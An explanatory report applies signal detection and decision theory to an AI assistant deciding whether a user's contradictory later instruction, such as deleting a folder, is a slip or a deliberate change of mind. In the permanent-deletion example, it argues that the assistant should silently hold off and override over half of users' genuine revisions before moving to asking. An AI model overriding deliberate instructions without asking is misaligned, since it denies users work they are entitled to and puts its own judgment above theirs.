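# Slip or change of mind: weighing the two errors when a user's instructions contradict

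## What is the choice when a later instruction contradicts an earlier one?

A user's later instruction to an AI assistant can contradict an earlier one. Suppose a user who is clearing out a disk tells the assistant "keep the 2024 folder", and an hour later writes "delete the 2024 folder". She may have changed her mind, or she may have left out a "not" or typed the wrong year. The message is the same in each case, so the assistant has to decide what to do without being able to tell from the wording which of these happened.

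The simplest rule is to follow the latest instruction, since people often change their minds and expect an assistant to keep up. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, makes this the default, with an exception for suspected errors such as a forgotten "not". An assistant that always obeys the latest message will occasionally destroy a folder because of a typing error, while one that guards against typing errors will occasionally obstruct a user who meant what she wrote. As long as slips and changes of mind look alike, no rule can eliminate both errors, and the best an assistant can do is balance them sensibly. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to decide from uncertain evidence whether something is present, fits this problem well, with a slip as the thing to detect.

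### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The word "slip" comes from the psychology of human error. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, the psychologist Donald Norman (1981) defined a slip as performing an action one did not intend. He examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and left out errors in setting goals, solving problems and making decisions. In *The Design of Everyday Things* (2013), Norman calls those errors mistakes, following a classification he developed with the British psychologist James Reason. Someone who slips has the right goal but executes it wrongly, while someone who makes a mistake carries out a wrong plan exactly as intended.

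In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason places lapses alongside slips. A lapse is a failure of memory storage, in which a person forgets an intention or a past action. In his medical examples, a physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A junior doctor who fails to adjust a kidney patient's dose, not knowing that kidney disease requires it, has made a mistake.

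Giving an instruction is an action, so the distinction applies to it too. *Design rules based on analyses of human error* (Norman, 1983) extends it to computer use, where a slip means that the user's intention was proper but the result did not conform to it. In this report, a *slip* is an instruction that differs from what the user meant to say, and a *revision* is a later instruction that the user gives deliberately to replace an earlier one, whether or not the change is wise.

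A user can write "delete the 2024 folder" by mistake in several ways. Naming the wrong year is what Norman calls a description-similarity slip, the right action on the wrong object. One of his former students came home from jogging and threw his sweaty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket. The slip is more likely when the objects have more in common and when there are more of them, so folders whose names differ by one digit are close to a worst case. A dropped "not" is an omission. Reason expects omissions to be the most frequent type of error, because a step can be left out at any stage, from forming the plan to checking on it, though his argument concerns steps in an action, and applying it to words in a message is an extrapolation. Habit can also produce the wrong instruction. A user who ends every clear-out by deleting last year's folder may type the usual line on the one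 occasion when she wanted an exception. Reason attributes about 40 per cent of absent-minded slips to strong habits that intrude in this way.

These slips are hard for the assistant to detect because the result reads well. Norman once said "reputation" for "representation" while leading a conference discussion, and he remarks that the wrong sentence was as grammatical and meaningful as the right one. Another speaker in his collection, while jogging with a colleague, gave his academic history as the exact reverse of the facts.

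The assistant also can't count on the user to notice a slip. Norman describes a driver who wanted a passenger to adjust the van's mirror but said "window". The confused passenger asked what to do, and the driver kept repeating "window" through several frustrating rounds. On Norman's account, the driver was checking that the word came out properly, but not that it was the right word. A user who rereads a mistaken "delete the 2024 folder" for typing errors will likewise find none. She also lacks the feedback people get when they do things by hand, like the person in Norman's collection who stopped just before pouring tea into an open can of tomatoes. The assistant deletes the folder for her, from a directory she may not open for months.

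### Two cases that fit the division badly

Suppose the user has forgotten that she asked the assistant to keep the folder. She intends to delete the 2024 folder, as she wrote, but she isn't revising her earlier instruction because she doesn't remember giving it.

The psychologists differ on how to classify the user who forgot her earlier instruction. *The Design of Everyday Things* treats a memory lapse as a mistake if the person forgets a goal or plan, and otherwise as a slip. Reason lists forgotten intentions and forgotten earlier actions under slips and lapses. For the assistant, the label matters less than whether a reminder could change her instruction. "You asked me an hour ago to keep it" could change it, just as it could for the user who dropped a "not", but a user who is deliberately revising already remembers the earlier request. Forgetting therefore counts as a slip from here on.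 This grouping is slightly too broad, because some forgetful users, once reminded, will say "delete it anyway", and deleting immediately would have done them no harm.

A user may also remember the earlier instruction and overrule it because she wrongly believes that the office server holds a copy of the folder. Norman would call this a knowledge-based mistake, one that comes from wrong or incomplete knowledge. His example is the "Gimli Glider", a Boeing 767 that had to make an emergency landing partly because someone had computed the weight of its fuel in pounds instead of kilograms. The user's error is not a slip, though losing the folder will hurt her just as much.

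Her instruction still counts as a revision, because she means what she wrote and knows what it replaces. An instruction can say exactly what the user intended even if the plan behind it is bad. Reason's 1990 definition, which the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course quotes, classes slips and lapses as failures of execution or storage, regardless of whether the guiding plan was adequate.

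In practice, bad plans are also hard to identify from outside. In a passage reproduced by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason observes that mistakes can go unnoticed for long periods and, even when detected, "can be a matter of debate". If a false belief were enough to turn a revision into a slip, the assistant could reclassify any decision it disagreed with. If it knows that the server holds no copy, it can tell her so without doubting that she meant her words, and then do what she decides.

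### Two states and three responses

The later instruction is either a slip or a revision, and the assistant doesn't know which. It can *execute* (carry out the later instruction), *ask* (check with the user first) or *hold* (keep to the earlier instruction without asking). In the table, C_S, C_R and k stand for losses to the user.

| Response | "Delete the 2024 folder" is a slip | "Delete the 2024 folder" is a revision |
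|---|---|---|
| Execute: delete the folder | Executed slip, at cost C_S | The user gets what she wants, at no cost |
| Ask: check before acting | The user corrects the slip, at cost k | Doubted revision (questioned), at cost k |
| Hold: keep the folder, say nothing | The folder survives, at no cost | Doubted revision (overridden), at cost C_R |

An *executed slip* is the error of carrying out a slip as if it were a revision. A *doubted revision* is the error of treating a revision as a slip. The assistant either *questions* the revision by asking about it or, worse, *overrides* it by ignoring it. The entries for asking assume that the user reads the question and answers it correctly, but the story of the van shows that this doesn't always happen.

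Reason describes the same pair of errors in human inspectors, who can miss a defect or report one that isn't there. Designers often tolerate the false reports on the principle that it is better to be safe than sorry. He warns that false alarms erode operators' trust in their warning systems, and that in a military defence system the principle can end in catastrophe. So holding to the earlier instruction is not always the safe response. It looks safe here because the later instruction is the destructive one. Had the user written "delete the 2024 folder tonight" and then "keep the 2024 folder", an assistant that held to the earlier instruction would destroy her files.

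Reason insists that circumstances largely determine how much harm an error does, and its psychological origin does not. Someone who switches on the kettle instead of the toaster is mildly embarrassed, but an operator at Chernobyl who made an equally ordinary slip with a control contributed to a reactor explosion. Managers, journalists and lawyers, he says, tend to assume that a terrible outcome must have been caused by a huge blunder. Norman mentions an experimental text editor in which typing "edit" while the program was waiting for a command destroyed the entire manuscript, and then the means of undoing the damage. In another program, the same four keystrokes might have wasted a few seconds.

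### The figures for the example

Comparing the errors requires estimating how much harm each does. The figures below are assumptions, in minutes of the user's time.

If the assistant moves the folder to a Trash from which the user can recover it, she needs 5 minutes (C_S) after an executed slip to notice, restore the folder and check that it is complete. If deletion is permanent, C_S is 3,000 minutes, or fifty hours, spent rebuilding what was in the folder. After an overridden revision, she needs 15 minutes (C_R) to discover that the folder is still there, work out why and give the instruction again. Reading and answering one question takes her half a minute (k). Other users would have different values. For example, someone who has promised a client to erase the records by noon would put C_R far above 15 minutes.

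The remaining figure is the *base rate*, the share of contradictory later instructions that are slips. In the example, it is 5 per cent. The probability p that a particular instruction is a slip, given all the assistant's evidence, may be well above or below the base rate.

The 5 per cent is the least certain of these figures. Norman refused to give percentages for his own collection because he thought they would mislead. Observers are selective in what they write down, the records are incomplete, and it is sometimes hard to decide what counts as an error. He thought that reliable frequencies would probably require carefully searching long video recordings of behaviour. Reason's 40 per cent for habit intrusions doesn't help, because it is a share of slips and doesn't measure how many instructions are slips. A user's competence doesn't justify assuming a lower rate either, since Norman found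 that slips are, if anything, more common among skilled people, who do routine things without paying attention.

An assistant shouldn't just minimise the number of its errors, because a count ignores how serious each one is. Suppose the assistant can't ask, and that of a hundred contradictions like the one about the folder, ninety-five are revisions and five are slips. An assistant that always executes makes five errors, while one that always holds makes ninety-five. Judged by the number of errors, executing is better by the same margin whether the deleted folders are in the Trash or gone for good.

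Measuring errors in lost minutes separates those two situations. With a recoverable Trash, always executing loses the users 5 × 5 = 25 minutes in all, and always holding loses them 95 × 15 = 1,425, so the policy with fewer errors happens to be the one that loses less time. With permanent deletion, always holding still loses 1,425 minutes, but always executing now loses 5 × 3,000 = 15,000, so holding loses about a tenth as much time despite making nineteen times as many errors. Since the two situations differ only in the time lost per error, the value of p at which the best response changes, the *threshold*, must depend on that time.

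## How do the two costs set the threshold?

Suppose for now that the assistant can't ask, and must either execute the later instruction or hold to the earlier one. Executing "delete the 2024 folder" does harm only if the instruction is a slip. That has probability p and costs C_S, so the expected loss from executing, meaning the average loss over many cases like this one, is p × C_S. Holding does harm only if the instruction is a revision, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C_R. The assistant should hold when holding has the smaller expected loss:

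(1 − p) × C_R < p × C_S

Adding p × C_R to both sides gives C_R < p × (C_R + C_S), and dividing by the sum of the costs gives the rule:

hold when p > C_R / (C_R + C_S)

The fraction on the right is the threshold. If the folder goes to a recoverable Trash, the threshold is 15 / (15 + 5) = 0.75, so the assistant should delete the folder unless it is more than 75 per cent sure that the user slipped. If deletion is permanent, the threshold is 15 / (15 + 3,000), or about 0.005, so a one in two hundred chance that the user slipped is enough reason to hold off.

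The second result means keeping a folder that the user almost certainly wants deleted. At p = 0.01, the expected loss is 30 minutes for executing and just under 15 minutes for holding. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the same threshold for programs that classify cases, and gives a parallel from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

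Multiplying both costs by the same number doesn't change the threshold, so a designer needs to know only how bad an executed slip is compared with an overridden revision, not what a minute of the user's time is worth. In the example, the slip is a third as bad with a Trash and 200 times as bad without one.

### If correct responses also cost something

The derivation set the cost of correct responses to zero. *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter by Landy, gives the general version, in which each of the four outcomes has its own value. Only two differences then matter: C_R is how much worse it is to override a revision than to execute it, and C_S is how much worse it is to execute a slip than to hold.

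Suppose the user typed 2024 and meant 2023. Holding saves the 2024 folder, but the 2023 folder is still on the disk, and she will need 15 minutes to find this out and ask again. She would have needed the same 15 minutes if the assistant had executed the slip, so they cancel out and the threshold doesn't change.

A cost that follows only one of the responses does move the threshold. Suppose the user later rereads her message in alarm and spends 2 minutes checking that the folder is still there. A correct hold then costs 2 minutes. If deleted files go to a Trash, an executed slip is now only 3 minutes worse than holding, and the threshold rises from 0.75 to 15 / 18, or about 0.83. With permanent deletion, the threshold barely changes because 2 minutes is so small compared with 3,000.

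Elkan objects to cost tables that assign zero to every correct decision. In his example, a dataset of German loan applicants, refusing a good customer costs 1 (the lost profit), lending to a bad one costs 5, and both correct decisions cost 0. A refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether the customer was good or bad, so the entries don't share a baseline and their totals won't match the bank's accounts. He is right about the accounts, but the choice between lending and refusing doesn't change, because it depends only on the two differences, 1 and 5, which a consistent table also has. In the folder example, the disk space that the user gains from a deletion can go into the table as a benefit of executing a revision or as a loss from overriding it. Entering it as both would count it twice, making C_R too high and the assistant too ready to execute.

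### Getting p from the evidence

To apply the rule, the assistant has to estimate p from evidence such as how similar the folder names are, whether the user gave a reason for the deletion, and whether she had the folder open this morning. Signal detection theory provides a way to do this.

Acoustics Today (2021) traces the theory to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan in the 1950s. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954), in *The theory of signal detectability*, considered an observer deciding whether a varying voltage is noise alone or a signal plus noise. Psychologists soon applied the same mathematics to people trying to hear a faint tone, and David Green and John Swets described this work in a 1966 textbook. The mathematics also applies to inputs other than voltages and tones. Tanner (1961), in *Implications of Psychophysical Data*, treats any situation with a chance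 of error as a problem for decision theory.

Here the slip is the signal, and holding counts as detecting it. Holding is a *hit* if the user slipped and a *false alarm* if the user changed their mind. Executing the instruction is a *miss* if it was a slip and a *correct rejection* if it was a revision.

The theory assumes that all the evidence can be combined into one number, x, which is higher the more the message looks like a slip. Slips tend to produce higher values than revisions, but the two ranges overlap. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with a test for glaucoma, an eye disease that usually goes with high pressure in the eye. In their made-up figures, healthy eyes have pressure readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either. A doctor who wants to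 be consistent has to choose a cut-off in that range, and will make mistakes wherever she puts it.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly the evidence points to a slip. It is the probability of seeing this evidence if the instruction is a slip, divided by the probability of seeing it if the instruction is a revision. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, multiplies it by the odds that held beforehand:

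p / (1 − p) = [P(slip) / P(revision)] × likelihood ratio

P(slip) is the base rate, 0.05 in the example, and P(revision) is 0.95. Suppose the message is full of typing errors, and that 30 per cent of slips come in such messages but only 10 per cent of revisions do. The likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises the odds of a slip from 1:19 to 3:19 and makes p about 0.14. That is far below the Trash threshold of 0.75 and far above the permanent-deletion threshold of 0.005, so the assistant should delete the folder if it would go to the Trash and keep it if the deletion would be permanent.

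The threshold can also go directly on the likelihood ratio. In terms of odds, the rule was to hold when p / (1 − p) exceeds C_R / C_S. Putting the right-hand side of Bayes' rule in place of p / (1 − p) and rearranging gives:

hold when likelihood ratio > β, where β = [P(revision) / P(slip)] × [C_R / C_S]

Swets and colleagues credit Peterson, Birdsall and Fox with this formula, in a version that includes the benefits of correct decisions. If deleted folders go to a Trash, β is 19 × 3 = 57, so the assistant should hold only on evidence at least 57 times as probable from a slip as from a revision. If deletion is permanent, β is 19 × 0.005 = 0.095. A message that favors neither reading has a likelihood ratio of 1, which is above this threshold, so the assistant holds by default. It should delete the folder only on evidence at least ten times as probable from a revision as from a slip.

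The base rate appears in β but not in the threshold on p, because p already includes it. An assistant that works with probabilities can use the same threshold for a careful typist and a careless one, as long as it adjusts p for each. One that works from a fixed list of suspicious features must change its cut-off whenever the base rate changes.

### Sensitivity and threshold

An assistant may be bad at telling slips from revisions, or it may tell them apart well but hold too readily or too rarely. Signal detection theory measures these two faults separately. *Sensitivity*, or d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the average evidence from slips and the average evidence from revisions, in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, the evidence doesn't help tell slips from revisions. Psychologists call the assistant's cut-off on the evidence the *criterion*, and it can move without changing d′.

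The usual graph for this is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Its vertical axis is the share of slips that the assistant holds, and its horizontal axis is the share of revisions that it overrides. An assistant that executes everything is at the bottom left, with no slips held and no revisions overridden, and one that holds everything is at the top right. As the cut-off moves from strict to lenient, the assistant's position moves from bottom left to top right along an arc that rises steeply at first and then flattens. The slope at any point equals the value of β that puts the assistant there.

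Moving along the arc trades one error for the other. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with mammography. If doctors follow up every woman whose probability of breast cancer is above 5 per cent, they catch 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 women without cancer. At 2 per cent, they catch 95 and wrongly alarm 50. If the distributions are normal, d′ is about 1.7 in the first case and 1.6 in the second, so the two points lie on nearly the same arc. The doctors are no better at reading mammograms at the lower threshold. They catch 15 more of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 30 more of every 100 women without cancer, and whether that is an improvement depends on how much each detection and each false alarm matters.

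Better evidence moves the whole arc towards the top left corner, where an assistant would hold every slip and execute every revision. For any point on the lower arc, some points on the higher one have fewer errors of both kinds. The area under the arc measures how good the evidence is. It equals the probability that an assistant shown one slip and one revision would pick out the slip, which is 50 per cent for worthless evidence and about 92 per cent when d′ is 2.

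In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the same separation in language models. They tested two small models on when to use a software tool. The models had nearly equal accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but one seldom used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. The first model should act more and the second less, a difference that accuracy scores alone don't show. The researchers shifted the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity, either by adjusting the models' internal activity or by training them to imitate the adjusted versions. Pushing models towards action improved accuracy in those that had acted too seldom and reduced it in those that had acted too often.

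Instructions to a model also seem to affect mainly the criterion. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. All 13 refused more readily under prompts that emphasised refusing than under prompts that emphasised answering, while their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones changed much less, and less consistently. Neither experiment tested slips, but if this result carries over to them, telling an assistant to "watch out for mistakes" would mostly make it hold more often, on revisions as well as slips.

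People who set a criterion by feel tend to set it badly. Landy reports that when one error is much worse than the other, or one state much rarer, people move their criterion in the right direction but typically not far enough. Swets and colleagues describe a US Air Force study from the 1970s in which 121 technicians used ultrasound to inspect the same 149 metal specimens for cracks. Some reported cracks in hardly any of the sound metal, and others in nearly all of it. A designer who set β by intuition in the folder example, where the best value is either 57 or 0.095, would probably choose a value too close to 1.

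### The example in numbers

To turn β into error rates, the example needs a value for d′ and a shape for the two distributions. Take both to be normal, with the same spread, and let d′ be 2. That is an assumption, though a plausible size. The models that Gupta and Tanwisuth tested averaged between 2.25 and 2.46 under three of the prompt types, on the different task of telling unsafe requests from safe ones. (They judged the three most advanced models on only 28 to 30 requests each.)

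Measure x in standard deviations, with the average revision at 0 and the average slip at 2. Landy shows that the best cut-off, c, is then

c = d′/2 + (ln β)/d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first term is the midpoint between the two averages, which would be the right cut-off if slips were as common as revisions and the two errors cost the same. The second term moves the cut-off up when β is above 1 and down when it is below.

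With a Trash, ln 57 is 4.04, so c = 1 + 2.02 = 3.02, about one standard deviation above the average slip. The assistant executes the 85 per cent of slips that fall below this threshold. Only 0.1 per cent of revisions lie above it. With permanent deletion, ln 0.095 is −2.35, so c = 1 − 1.18 = −0.18. This is slightly below the average revision, so the assistant overrides more than half of all revisions.

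| | Recoverable Trash | Permanent deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on p | 0.75 | 0.005 |
| β | 57 | 0.095 |
| Cut-off c | 3.02 | −0.18 |
| Slips executed | 85% | 1.5% |
| Revisions overridden | 0.1% | 57% |
| Loss per 1,000 contradictions | 230 minutes | 10,300 minutes |
| Loss if the assistant ignores the evidence | 250 minutes (always execute) | 14,250 minutes (always hold) |

With a Trash, the assistant is right to carry out 85 per cent of slips, even though this looks careless. Each executed slip loses the user only 5 minutes. To catch more slips, the assistant would have to override more revisions, losing the user 15 minutes each time, and revisions are nineteen times as common as slips. Using the evidence therefore saves only 20 minutes per thousand contradictions compared with always obeying the latest message.

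The evidence is worth much more when deletion is permanent, and better evidence is worth even more. If d′ were 3 instead of 2, the assistant would override 24 per cent of revisions instead of 57 and execute 1.1 per cent of slips instead of 1.5, and the loss would fall by about half. But better evidence doesn't always reduce both errors, because the best cut-off moves too. With a Trash, raising d′ from 2 to 3 cuts executed slips from 85 to 44 per cent but raises overridden revisions from 0.13 to 0.22 per cent. Holding a little more often is now worthwhile because the assistant is right much more often when it suspects a slip.

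The assumption of equal spread is shakier. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applied the theory to how language models separate their correct answers from their incorrect ones, and found unequal spread in every model it tested. The evidence from slips could easily vary more than the evidence from revisions, since some slips are glaring and others leave no trace. If the standard deviation for slips were 1.25 times that for revisions, a milder difference than most of those models showed, the best policy under permanent deletion would override 77 per cent of revisions instead of 57, and still execute 1.4 per cent of slips. With a Trash, the assistant would execute 80 per cent of slips instead of 85. The exact percentages therefore depend on the shape of the curves, but the assistant would still be far more cautious under permanent deletion than with a Trash.

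### Why most of the held instructions are genuine

If 50 of a thousand contradictions under permanent deletion are slips and 950 are revisions, the assistant holds 49 of the slips and 542 of the revisions. About 92 per cent of the 591 instructions it refuses to carry out are therefore what the user wanted.

This follows from the low base rate. The assistant holds nearly all slips but also more than half of revisions, so slips are only slightly more common among held instructions (about 8 per cent) than among all contradictions (5 per cent). Holding is still the better choice for these instructions, because the average loss is about 14 minutes from holding one and 250 minutes from carrying it out.

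Rare conditions produce the same pattern in medicine and security, even with much better tests. Swets and colleagues cite an estimate for a company that screens its employees for HIV, where about 3 in 1,000 carry the virus. Only 13 per cent of those who tested positive on both a good screening test and a confirmatory test would be infected. They also describe a proposed luggage scanner that would have caught 95 per cent of plastic explosives and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of harmless bags. Because hardly any bags contain explosives, it would have raised an estimated 5 million false alarms for each bomb it found.

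The base rate, assumed so far to be 5 per cent, also affects how often the assistant should hold an instruction. If 20 per cent of contradictions were slips, the best policy under permanent deletion would override 83 per cent of revisions, and 77 per cent of the held instructions would be genuine. If only 1 per cent were slips, it would override 26 per cent of revisions, but 97 per cent of the held instructions would be genuine. When slips are rarer, the assistant interferes less but is mistaken more often when it does. It also misses more slips, executing 9 per cent of them in the last case instead of 1.5 per cent.

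Designers often leave the base rate out when they set a threshold. According to Swets and colleagues, manufacturers set the cut-offs for early HIV tests when the tests were for screening donated blood, and nobody changed them when doctors began to use the tests on patients. Infection rates ranged from about 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. With the same costs, the best β would have been about 3,000 for the first group and about 1 for the second.

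For the user with the permanent delete, no threshold gives a good result. An assistant that overrides more than half of her deliberate revisions is barely usable, and it still destroys a folder by mistake about once in every 1,400 contradictions. If it were more obedient and overrode only 10 per cent of revisions, it would execute 24 per cent of slips, and the loss per thousand contradictions would rise from 10,300 minutes to about 36,900. Most of the 10,300 minutes comes from overridden revisions, which take her 15 minutes each, whereas answering a question would take half a minute. Swets and colleagues point out that a decision-maker with more than two possible actions can set more than one threshold. Law schools do this with applicants' test scores and grades. They presumptively admit applicants above one line, presumptively reject those below another, and read the applications in between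 more closely.

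## When is it better to ask than to guess?

When a user's instructions contradict, an assistant can follow the later one if it is probably a change of mind, hold off if it is probably a slip, and ask the user about cases in between. Suppose for now that every question carries the same penalty, k, and that the user reads it and answers correctly. A later section drops the second assumption, since people often approve prompts without reading them.

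The expected loss is p × C_S from executing, k from asking and (1 − p) × C_R from holding. Executing is better than asking when p × C_S is less than k, and holding is better than asking when (1 − p) × C_R is less than k. Dividing by the costs gives two thresholds in place of one:

execute when p < k / C_S

hold when 1 − p < k / C_R

ask when p lies between k / C_S and 1 − k / C_R

The range for asking exists only if k / C_S is smaller than 1 − k / C_R, which rearranges to

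k < C_S × C_R / (C_S + C_R)

The right-hand side is the expected loss at the old threshold, where executing and holding are equally bad and the expected loss from guessing is highest. If the loss from asking is greater than that, the assistant should never ask, and the single threshold applies as before. In the folder example, the limit is 3.75 minutes with a Trash and just under 15 with permanent deletion. The question takes half a minute, so in both cases asking is better than guessing near the threshold.

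| | Recoverable Trash | Permanent deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Execute when p is below | 0.1 | 0.00017 |
| Hold when p is above | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Expected loss from executing at p = 0.05 | 0.25 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Expected loss from asking | 0.5 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Expected loss from holding at p = 0.05 | 14.25 minutes | 14.25 minutes |
| Best response at p = 0.05 | Execute | Ask |

The threshold for holding is the same in both columns because holding risks only overriding a revision, which wastes 15 minutes either way. The assistant must be much surer before it deletes without asking when deletion is permanent. It can then accept only a one in 6,000 chance of a slip, compared with one in ten when there is a Trash.

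Being able to ask changes the best response to the message full of typing errors, where p is about 0.14, in both cases. With a Trash, the assistant was right to delete the folder when it couldn't ask, but deleting has an expected loss of 0.68 minutes, so asking is now slightly better. With permanent deletion, the assistant should now ask instead of holding.

Asking helps most where guessing worked worst. Over 1,000 contradictions under permanent deletion, with d′ still at 2, the assistant asks about roughly 970 and loses the user 493 minutes, compared with 10,300 when it had to guess. Asking every time, without looking at the evidence, would lose only 500 minutes. With a Trash, asking every time would lose twice as much time as always executing. There the assistant asks about 117 of the 1,000, of which 36 are slips, and loses the user 125 minutes, compared with 230 when it had to guess. Quick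 questions therefore reverse an earlier result, because the evidence now saves more time with a Trash (125 minutes) than with permanent deletion (7 minutes).

### What a question is worth

In decision theory, the *value of information* is how much better a decision-maker expects to do by learning something before deciding. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this to language-model agents that can ask their users questions. For each possible answer, their agent estimates how well it could then act, and it averages these estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is. It then subtracts its estimate for acting immediately, and asks only if the difference exceeds the burden of asking.

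In the folder example, a correct answer removes the whole expected loss, so the question is worth the expected loss of the best guess. At p = 0.05, that is 0.25 minutes if deleted files go to the Trash and 14.25 minutes if deletion is permanent. With permanent deletion, an assistant that couldn't ask would hold off on deleting, because deleting would have an expected loss of 150 minutes.

The assistant is 95 per cent sure of a revision in both cases, yet the question is worth 57 times as much in one as in the other. An assistant that asked only when it was less than 90 per cent confident would ask in neither case. A question is worth most at the old threshold, which is 0.75 with a Trash and 0.005 with permanent deletion, rather than at p = 0.5, where the assistant is most uncertain.

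Dong and colleagues compared their method with several simpler ones, including asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The tasks were guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, recommending a flight and shopping online. Their stakes differed, so a correct animal earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10. In 18 of 20 conditions, the method did at least as well as the best alternative, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand. However, the users in these tasks had left out details, not contradicted themselves.

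Some unknown facts are also not worth asking about. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a benchmark for agents that help people make plans, measures how much a missing fact matters by how much worse the plan can turn out if the agent never learns it. Some of the facts are controls that don't affect the plan. The assistant with the folder may not know whether the user wants more disk space or is tidying up for a successor, but it has no reason to ask if it would delete the same files either way.

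### LookOut and the reject option

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derives the same three-way choice for LookOut, a scheduling assistant built at Microsoft Research. LookOut read the email the user had open and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked her, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

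Horvitz starts with four utilities, one for each combination of acting or not acting with the user wanting the service or not. The expected utilities of acting and not acting are both straight lines when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service. The lines cross at a probability he calls p*, above which the system should act. In the folder example, the probability that the user wants the action is 1 − p, and p* is C_S / (C_S + C_R). With a Trash, p* is 0.25, which is equivalent to the earlier threshold of 0.75 for p.

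Asking adds a third line. It usually lies below the line for acting when the user wants the service and above it when she doesn't, because a needless question is less annoying than a needless appointment. The two new thresholds are where it crosses the other two lines. Horvitz gives the question a separate utility for each kind of user. The folder example uses the same k for everybody, which leaves out the offence a question can give to someone who meant what she wrote.

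LookOut's thresholds could change with the situation. p* falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help her is worse then, and rises when she is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted appointment window is worse. Users could enter their own utilities or simply set the two thresholds. Setting thresholds is easier, but Horvitz points out that they still imply a judgment about how bad each error is, even if nobody writes it down. A user who chose her thresholds when deleted files went to a Trash would have the wrong ones on a disk without it.

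In pattern recognition, asking corresponds to the *reject option*, which lets a program decline to classify a case. Chow derived the best rule for using it in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* states the rule in terms of costs, with the program abstaining when its expected loss from classifying exceeds the cost of rejecting. Substituting k for the cost of rejecting, and the smaller of p × C_S and (1 − p) × C_R for the expected loss, gives the same two thresholds.

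Someone else has to settle the cases the program rejects. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) give the example of tumour diagnosis, where a misdiagnosis has severe consequences and a reliable answer takes scientific expertise. In the folder example, the expert is the user, who is usually the only person who knows what she meant.

Chow also showed how to calculate a program's error rate from the share of cases it rejects at each threshold. In principle, a developer who never learns which deletions were slips could estimate how many were from how often the assistant would ask at different values of k. But both this method and Chow's rule need accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* found that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, which an assistant's estimates of p certainly will.

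### How many times to ask

If the user always answers correctly, asking once is enough. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive the best number of confirmations when people sometimes answer wrongly. They propose an AI agent whose objective is to preserve people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have. Such an agent has reason to check an order because the person may have given it by mistake, and because she can't change her mind once the agent has done something irreversible. The agent will eventually obey, though, because otherwise she could never reach the goal behind the order.

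In their model, a person wants the agent to do either A or B. She gives an order and then confirms it a fixed number of times, making n choices in all. Each choice is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others. If she confirms every time, the agent acts. If any confirmation fails, she starts again. Every choice takes one step of time, and each step multiplies the value of reaching her goal by γ, a number slightly below 1. The agent picks the n that maximises

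γⁿ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [1 − γⁿ(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ − εⁿ)]

The numerator is the discounted probability that she gets every choice right in the first round. The denominator adds the chance of succeeding in a later round after a failed confirmation.

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 10 per cent, the expression is 0.891 for n = 1, 0.964 for n = 2 and 0.958 for n = 3. The best n is 2, so the agent asks for confirmation once. One confirmation catches most of the mistakes, and the benefit of a second doesn't justify the extra time. The agent would also ask once if people made mistakes 5 per cent of the time.

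A higher error rate doesn't always justify more questions. For the same γ, the best policy is to ask nothing if 1 per cent of choices are wrong and to ask twice if 30 per cent are. At 50 per cent, it is again best to ask nothing, because the answers are no better than coin tosses and mostly send the person back to the start.

The result depends heavily on the mistakes being independent. A user who has confused 2023 with 2024 may well confirm the wrong folder every time, like the driver who kept saying "window". The formula also counts a wrong action only as a missed goal, however much damage it does, so it gives the same number of questions for moving a folder to the Trash as for deleting it permanently. The formula provides stronger support for asking one question than for asking several.

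On a job with many steps, the assistant also has to decide how often to check in with the user. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise AI agents on tasks such as booking a hotel. They usually looked at the final result and, if something was wrong, searched the history for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the rest.

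The researchers turned this sequence into a model that counts only time. Checking more often means more time spent confirming but leaves fewer steps to search and redo after an error. An algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time, given how long each activity takes and how likely the agent is to get each step right. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, it places a check after nearly every step if the agent gets 70 per cent or fewer right, and only one, at the end, if the agent gets 99 per cent right.

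Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 participants, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checkpoints, 13.5 per cent less than the 265 seconds they took when participants checked only at the end. Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks. Each intermediate check took 38 per cent less time because participants had only the latest steps to review.

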